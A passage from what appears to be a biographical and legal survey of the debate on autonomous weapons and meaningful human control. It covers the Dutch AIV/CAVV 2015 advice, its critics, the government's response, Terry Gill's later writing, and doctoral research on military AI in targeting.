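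A British organization called Article 36, named after the treaty provision, wanted human control over each individual attack. The committee looked for control in the wider loop instead, because that is where people decide what to attack, with which weapon and within what limits. But it adopted the organization's account of what weakens control. The risk to civilians grows if a weapon operates for longer, covers a larger area, has broader target criteria, or works among more objects that might match those criteria. For example, a weapon that recognizes vehicles by their heat and shape might attack a school bus.

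The committee saw no need for a new legal rule. A commander already has to verify the target, choose a suitable weapon and limit the harm to civilians, which requires the knowledge and judgement that the three components describe. The committee therefore called meaningful human control "a standard deriving from existing legislation and practices". It wanted officials to use the standard as a benchmark in Article 36 reviews, and engineers to design weapons that give people relevant information in time to act on it. It also recommended an international guide to how existing law applies, with examples of good practice.

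If a weapon learned to change its own rules and its behaviour became unpredictable, a commander could no longer be sure of complying with IHL. The committee concluded that nobody should use weapons that are no longer under meaningful human control. It reasoned that existing law already rules out their use, so a separate prohibition would add little.

PAX (2015) criticized this reasoning within weeks, under the heading "the loop as loophole". It argued that the committee had stretched the loop to cover the whole targeting process, which placed human control so early that none remained over the selection and attack themselves. The Harpy example partly supports this, since two commanders could follow the same six steps and still leave very different amounts to the weapon, depending on the area and the hours they allow it. The committee treated such limits as matters of degree and set no minimum.

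PAX also doubted that Article 36 reviews could be relied on so heavily. Only a small group of states conducted them, and they did so in private. Cluster munitions had passed national reviews before many states came to regard them as indiscriminate. The committee had recognized part of this problem and advised the government to press other countries to conduct more reviews and be more open about the results. Until they agree to do so, each government decides for itself whether its control over a weapon is meaningful.

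### Who answers for an unlawful attack

Human Rights Watch had argued in *Mind the Gap*, published in April 2015, that nobody could be held responsible for violations by a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. The committee replied that accountability shifts to an earlier moment. A rifleman decides to use force when the target is in view. With an autonomous weapon, a commander makes that decision by deploying it and a soldier carries it out by activating it, so both may be accountable for what follows. Neither can plead that the weapon was complex or that hours had passed, since these are reasons to use it more cautiously.

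The committee conceded one of the organization's points. The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A machine is not a subordinate and cannot be punished, so prosecutors would usually have to rely on the commander's own decision to deploy the weapon.

That is simple in principle if the commander wanted to kill civilians, but harder if the commander did not want their deaths and knowingly accepted a substantial risk of them, for example by using the weapon in surroundings it was not designed for. Dutch law can punish such recklessness as a war crime, but Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause a consequence such as civilian deaths, or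 have known that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

AIV and CAVV reported that most scholars read this wording as excluding recklessness, and that the International Criminal Court has generally done the same in its decisions. They acknowledged that this reading would leave an accountability gap at the Court, but answered that the judges could still interpret the article differently and that every national legal system covers some form of recklessness. In their conclusions, however, they denied that any gap exists as long as people decide on deployment. That goes too far, because national courts help only if a government is willing to prosecute its own officers, and the Court exists partly for cases in which governments are unwilling.

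An autonomous weapon may also fail in a way nobody could have foreseen. The committee considered this basically no different from the failure of other weapons, though it accepted that complexity makes failure more likely. There may be no guilty individual in such a case, but a state can still be responsible if it tested the weapon poorly or trained its commanders badly. The committee cited a parallel case in which a claims commission held Eritrea responsible for an air raid on Mekele in Ethiopia because it had used "utterly inexperienced" pilots. Civilians find it harder to get compensation, because they often have to sue a foreign state that may claim immunity.

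### Human dignity and the call for a moratorium

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obey the law and cause fewer deaths than soldiers would. This objection would remain even if courts could always find someone to blame. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin instead argued that machines may eventually comply with IHL better than people because they feel no anger and need not kill to protect themselves. Human Rights Watch pointed out that machines also lack compassion.

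The committee did not choose between these views. It held that dignity raises no serious problem as long as people keep meaningful control, because they have intended the use of force even if a weapon picks the individual target. Heyns had moved some way towards this position by April 2015. He told the experts meeting under the weapons convention that states could and should use autonomous weapons in armed conflict as long as these remained "good tools" under meaningful human control. He also saw some promise in treating pre-programmed limits on area and time as a form of control.

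How much people may decide in advance remained in dispute. The question is less pressing for a weapon that targets radars than for one that targets people, and the committee's reply on dignity does not separate the two. The committee's doubts about distinction would rule out most weapons that target people, but unlike Heyns's objection, they depend on the limits of the technology, which may change.

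Heyns had also called in 2013 for a moratorium on testing, producing and using such weapons until states agreed on a framework for them. In July 2015 more than a thousand scientists and entrepreneurs signed a letter supporting a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The committee thought a moratorium inadvisable because existing law restricted the weapons, and people in the wider loop could check that the weapons were used lawfully.

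The committee also considered a moratorium unfeasible. Much of the technology comes from civilian industry, and inspectors can find plutonium more easily than they can prove that a piece of software belongs to a weapon. States had not agreed on a definition, so the committee asked, "a moratorium on what?" Only Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan were known to support a moratorium or a ban.

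The point about inspection is the strongest of these. The missing definition is a weaker objection, because the committee had just written one and had concluded that nobody should use weapons without meaningful human control. The small number of supporters showed that a treaty was unachievable in 2015, but not that the Netherlands should avoid arguing for one. PAX replied that states had added treaties on chemical weapons, landmines and blinding lasers to the existing law when they found it insufficient.

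### The government's response

The ministers, Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016), replied on 4 March 2016 in *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*. They accepted the committee's definition and its view that meaningful human control needed no new rules. They agreed that there was no accountability gap as long as people exercised such control in the wider loop, and stressed the need to train those responsible for deployment. They also agreed that a moratorium was not feasible at the time, but they were firmer than the committee on fully autonomous weapons. They rejected the development and use of such weapons in advance because these could not comply with international law.

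They also promised to propose the interpretative guide at the next meeting under the weapons convention, in April 2016. In November 2015 the Netherlands had asked for a formal group of government experts to examine meaningful human control, but several countries thought it was too early. The two ministries were also paying for doctoral research on the concept, supervised by the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam.

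PAX's *Killer robots het kabinet ziet het probleem niet* (2016) repeated the objection to the wider loop, fundamentally disagreeing that influence over the programming, the choice of targets and the moment of activation was enough. The government later said, in a document published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that its policy still rested largely on the 2015 advice, which the two bodies were then updating for a new edition in 2021. It now added that the requirement to keep people in the wider loop applied to the selection of targets and the use of the weapon as well as to the broader targeting process.

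## Retirement, later writing and research on military AI, 2016 to 2026

In the decade after the Dutch report, Gill seldom wrote about autonomous weapons. No title on his publication list at the Amsterdam Centre for International Law, which covers 2013 to 2023, mentions them or artificial intelligence. The topics include self-defence, the wars in Syria and Ukraine, cyber warfare, peace operations and human rights law. He discussed AI as part of wider work on jus ad bellum, and one of his doctoral students wrote about it at book length.

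### Remote warfare and the law in 2040

*Some Legal and Operational Considerations regarding Remote Warfare* (2017), which Gill wrote with Jelle van Haaster and Mark Roorda, examines drones and cyber operations. The three traced remote warfare from the bombing of enemy industry in the Second World War, through the intercontinental missiles of the Cold War, to weapons that strike far from any battlefield or disrupt an enemy's communications. Lawyers generally agreed that international humanitarian law applied to these newer weapons, so they looked at where its application was unclear.

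The chapter appeared in the *Research Handbook on Remote Warfare*, which has a separate part on autonomous weapons by other lawyers. Autonomy would otherwise have been a natural next subject, since Roorda's earlier paper on NATO targeting had given the Dutch committee the six steps of its wider loop. Treating the two subjects separately makes sense because the crew of an ordinary drone watches the target on a screen and decides when to fire. Distance raises questions about where and whom a state may strike, but a person clearly still chooses the target.

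Gill came closer to AI in *The Jus ad Bellum Anno 2040* (2022), an essay for West Point, the US Army's academy. It followed a workshop that the academy's Lieber Institute held in the summer of 2020 on what the law of armed conflict might look like two decades later, as one of the organizers recalled in Articles of War's *The Law of Armed Conflict in 2040* (2022). According to a summary by David Graham, a retired American colonel, in *Dave Graham reviews “The Future Law of Armed Conflict” (Part 1)* (2022), Gill concluded that weapons using AI would have no significant effect on jus ad bellum, but that hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, might. The *Caroline* standard lets a state strike first only when an attack is imminent. This assumes that the state can see the attack coming and has time to decide, which it may not have against a hypersonic missile.

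His conclusion about AI is convincing for most weapons. A swarm of self-guiding drones that crosses a border and bombs an air base is an armed attack, just as a squadron of piloted bombers would be. The conclusion is less convincing if governments use AI to detect attacks and recommend a response. If both sides did so, each would have less time to check whether an alarm was false, and the *Caroline* standard would come under the same pressure Gill expected from hypersonic missiles.

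In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard proposed that the law should allow AI systems to authorize self-defence against grave threats that are not yet imminent, a position they called "highly provocative". In 2002, Gill had rejected force against such threats, even when a president ordered it.

Graham mainly criticized the essay's political assumptions. Gill had written that no major power had openly repudiated the post-war system, and he expected its fundamental rules to last. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put both points in doubt, though Graham did not blame Gill for failing to foresee it. Gill also predicted a Security Council with different permanent members and less appetite for intervening without consent. He thought the rules might look the same in 2040, but that more powers would compete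 over what they mean. His view of AI weapons does not depend on these assumptions or predictions.

He returned to the subject in a book with Kinga Tibori Szabó on the use of force. Tibori Szabó, a lawyer, had already written with him on self-defence against armed groups. One chapter, *New Technologies of Warfare and the Law on the Use of Force* (2023), covers cyber warfare, hybrid warfare, drones, autonomous weapons and hypersonic weapons in nineteen pages. Gill and Tibori Szabó held that governments would always take the decision to use force with autonomous weapons "at the political/strategic level". This is partly a prediction about how governments will behave, and a strong one because it allows no exceptions.

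Michael Schmitt, who had directed the Tallinn project, quoted the passage and agreed with it in *The Influence of Weaponry on the Jus ad Bellum* (Articles of War, 2024). But he pointed out that a weapon can make a government more willing to use force even when the government itself makes the decision. Autonomous weapons put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk and free them for other tasks. An opponent that has no such weapons and no defence against them is a tempting target. An opponent may also be less hesitant to shoot at a machine. Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019 and Russia brought down another in 2023, and neither expected the reaction that dead pilots might have provoked. Schmitt's examples are remotely piloted aircraft, but the reasoning applies at least as well to autonomous ones.

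Gill's introduction to the book, *The Use of Force and the International Legal System* (Articles of War, 2024), mentions new weapons only in passing. He was more interested in how the branches of international law fit together, and argued that jus ad bellum continues to apply after the fighting starts, a point he also made in a lecture that year. The outline in *Necessity and Proportionality ad bellum* (2024) covers the role of both conditions in targeting, and how far and how long a state may fight in self-defence, but does not mention AI.

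The argument still matters for autonomous weapons. Suppose a state repels a small border raid and then releases a weapon that searches for radars across all of its neighbour's territory. Every radar it destroys may be a lawful target under IHL, yet the attack as a whole may be out of proportion to the raid. The limits a commander sets on where and for how long the weapon operates therefore have to satisfy both IHL and the law of self-defence.

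### Retirement and a volume on control

In September 2019, two months after he left the Defence Academy, Gill became an Officer in the Order of Orange-Nassau, a royal honour, for his contribution to legal education and research in support of the armed forces. He gave up the Amsterdam chair a year later. He continued to teach courses there on IHL, military operations and the use of force, and lectured elsewhere, including at the Hybrid Threat Centre in Helsinki. According to the Amsterdam Centre for International Law, he was also supervising four doctoral candidates as an emeritus professor.

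His colleagues' tribute, *Military Operations and the Notion of Control Under International Law*, came out the month he left the chair. Twenty-nine people wrote its 21 chapters, and 14 of them had written or were writing a doctorate under Gill. The editors chose control as the theme because it matters in many parts of military law. A state that controls foreign territory may become an occupier, with duties towards its inhabitants. Soldiers who hold a detainee must respect that person's human rights. Commanders control the scale of force through targeting procedures and rules of engagement.

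Three chapters deal with autonomous weapons. Hans Boddens Hosang wrote on rules of engagement, Jeroen van den Boogaard and Mark Roorda on human control, and Robin Geiß on state control and responsibility. Gill had also worked on all three subjects, and had written with Boddens Hosang, Roorda and Geiß.

Control works differently in the debate on weapons than in most of the law the volume covers. Under the law of occupation, an army has duties because it controls territory, and it loses most of them when it withdraws. If lawyers reasoned the same way about autonomous weapons, a commander who kept less control would bear less responsibility. The Dutch committee had avoided that result in 2015 by requiring control and tying responsibility to the decision to deploy.

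### Kwik's thesis on the commander's task

Gill supervised Jonathan Kwik's doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies*. According to the university, he did so with Tom van Engers, a specialist in computing and law, and Harmen van der Wilt assisted. Kwik defended the thesis on 14 February 2024 and received the degree with distinction.

States agreed that they must use autonomous weapons in conformity with IHL, but it was much less clear how a field commander should do so when ordering an attack. Kwik started from this problem. He spent the first year of his doctorate studying the technology because he thought lawyers often lacked a concrete understanding of what it could and could not do. He then worked through the existing targeting rules from the commander's point of view.

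One of his examples, which he gave to the Asser Institute in *I am bridging the gap between the technical and the legal domains* (2024), is a military convoy driving through a forest where insurgents may be waiting. An active defence system on the vehicles detects threats and fires at them automatically. The system could save the soldiers' lives, but it might also fire at something that isn't a threat.

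The first group of questions in the thesis is about information. The officer in charge of such a convoy would need to know what the sensors react to, how often they are wrong, and who else is in the forest. A system that recognizes rifles may perform well on a closed road but badly in the hunting season. Kwik also asked commanders to consider enemy countermeasures. Insurgents who have watched the system might learn how to hide from it or make it fire at a farmhouse.

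The law forbids the officer to use the system if it cannot distinguish insurgents from villagers in that forest, or if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is harder to meet, since the system may fire before anyone can react. Extra precautions might help, such as switching it off near a village or limiting the directions in which it can fire. The officer should also ask whether the system is the best military choice, since a foot patrol ahead of the vehicles might find an ambush with less risk to others. Kwik's last question is when somebody may be criminally liable for the harm.

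Time can matter as much as place. Kwik imagined a drone that works well for 25 minutes and attacks a hospital in the next five. A commander who saw only its average accuracy in a test report would not know of this risk. The commander would need to know how the drone's behaviour changes, for example as the light fades or as it flies from open country into a town. The Dutch committee had already warned in general terms that long searches were riskier, and Kwik specified what a commander has to find out before launch.

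The thesis presents much of this as flowcharts for commanders and military organizations. The flowcharts serve what Gill called the "vertical" function of the law of military operations, turning rules into orders. They can keep a tired staff officer from forgetting a question, but they cannot determine how many civilian deaths would be excessive. They also require information about the weapon, for which the commander usually has to rely on its engineers.

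Rather than asking for new law, Kwik wanted lawyers to reinterpret IHL in light of what AI can and cannot do. He hoped the thesis would be a first step towards an AI manual like the Tallinn Manual. The Dutch committee's proposal for an interpretative guide had a similar aim. Experts can write such a manual faster than states can negotiate a treaty, but it is not binding, and the Tallinn experts often disagreed on the questions where users most needed an answer.

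He also thought military AI would be almost impossible to prohibit because it has so many advantages. That is probably right for military AI as a whole, which includes software for sorting intelligence and protecting convoys, but it is a weaker argument against banning particular weapons. Landmines are also useful, yet most states have given them up, although the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning them.

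### The forecasts of 2015 after ten years

The Dutch committee had expected people to remain responsible for distinction, proportionality and precaution for at least ten years, a period that ended in October 2025. The forecast was correct about the law. Kwik assumes throughout the thesis that the commander must make these judgements and may have to answer for them in court.

The committee had also doubted that a machine could judge proportionality. In a 2022 chapter that Graham reviewed alongside Gill's, the American lawyer Ashley Deeks still found it exceptionally difficult to translate that rule and others like it into code. This difficulty matters less now because AI models learn from examples and don't need the rule written out for them, and current models can produce a reasoned assessment of a planned attack.

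The committee's better reason was that the value of a military advantage is partly subjective and can change within minutes. A bridge may be worth a great deal to a commander who plans to cross the river tomorrow, and little once the crossing is cancelled. Two competent commanders may also disagree about how many deaths destroying the bridge would justify. Testers therefore have no agreed right answers to check a machine against, however advanced the technology. This is a good reason to keep the decision with somebody who is accountable for it.

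It is too early to judge the forecast that fully autonomous weapons were unlikely in the coming decades, since only one decade has passed. The technical part of the forecast looks weaker than it did, because AI agents can now plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The other part was that no state would have a reason to let a weapon choose its own military objectives. Gill and Tibori Szabó took much the same view in 2023, and it depends more on what governments want than on what engineers can build.

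The AIV and CAVV changed their advice before the ten years were over. In 2015 they had thought a separate prohibition would add little to existing law. In their report of December 2021, they kept human control as the central requirement but advised the government to seek an international ban on fully autonomous weapons and rules for partially autonomous ones. This brought them closer to their critics at PAX, who had argued that existing law was not enough.

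International support for negotiations also grew. In 2015 the committee could name only five supporters of a moratorium or a ban. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and only three voted against, but the resolution called for further consultations, not a ban. The main talks continued under the weapons convention. In 2023 its members had asked their expert group to work out the elements of an agreement, leaving open whether it would be binding. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force in late 2026. The committee was therefore right that a quick agreement was out of reach, but its question "a moratorium on what?" has become less of an obstacle, since states can ban one class of weapons and regulate another.

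### Software in the wider loop

The 2015 report contained little on decision-support systems, which now handle much of the work before an attack. Armies have used AI to analyse data in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, as the Asser Institute noted in *Jonathan Kwik discusses the use of autonomous weapon technologies* (2024). Deeks described a system that examines video and predicts whether a person is a soldier, a civilian or a medic. Such a system is not an autonomous weapon under the committee's definition, because a person still decides whether to attack.

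But it does affect the wider loop, where the committee had looked for human control. Suppose software gives an officer a list of twenty buildings, each with a score for how likely it is to be a command post. The officer approves twelve and a pilot bombs them. People made both decisions, but most of what the officer knew about the buildings came from the software. If the officer cannot find out why a building scored highly, the decision is conscious but not well informed, so it does not meet the committee's standard of meaningful human control, which requires both.

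Software may also improve the decision. Deeks thought that armies wanted AI largely to manage uncertainty, which is constant in a city at war, and that a good prediction could make an attack faster and more likely to comply with the law. An officer without the software might choose from the same twenty buildings based on a rumour. Whether the software leads to a better choice depends on how well it works and whether the officer has time to question it.

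Klaudia Klonowska studied how armies build and use AI systems in *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), a doctoral thesis defended in Amsterdam on 18 March 2026. Her supervisors were Gill's successor, Marten Zwanenburg, and Thilo Marauhn, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War* (2026). She found that armies introduce AI slowly and experimentally, contrary to the popular promise of faster and better decisions. Engineers work beside commanders and keep modifying and retraining the models. Klonowska called this "tinkering" and argued that the hope of gradual improvement can hide faults built into the technology.

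She explained the legal difficulty in a University of Amsterdam interview, *AI's mistakes in warfare* (2026). Engineers have to tinker with a system to make it meet the army's needs, but they usually cannot test the updated version adequately, and a small change in the code can have large consequences. This is a serious problem for the safeguards that the Dutch committee and Kwik relied on. An Article 36 review completed in March may not describe the system in use in June, and a commander who carefully follows a flowchart may enter the previous version's error rate. Armies could refuse updates during an operation, but they would then keep the faults that the updates were meant to correct.

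A week after Klonowska's defence, Taylor Woodcock defended *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026) in Amsterdam, also under supervisors other than Gill. Woodcock asked how machine learning shapes the assessments that IHL requires, whereas lawyers usually ask whether a new technology complies with IHL. Deeks had raised the related possibility that software that puts numbers on the factors in an attack decision could push commanders to explain how they weigh them, which would make their decisions easier to review. Commanders weigh these factors somewhat differently from one another and seldom have to explain how. The software could also lead them to treat the displayed number of expected deaths as the whole proportionality judgement, although the rule also requires them to judge the attack's military value.
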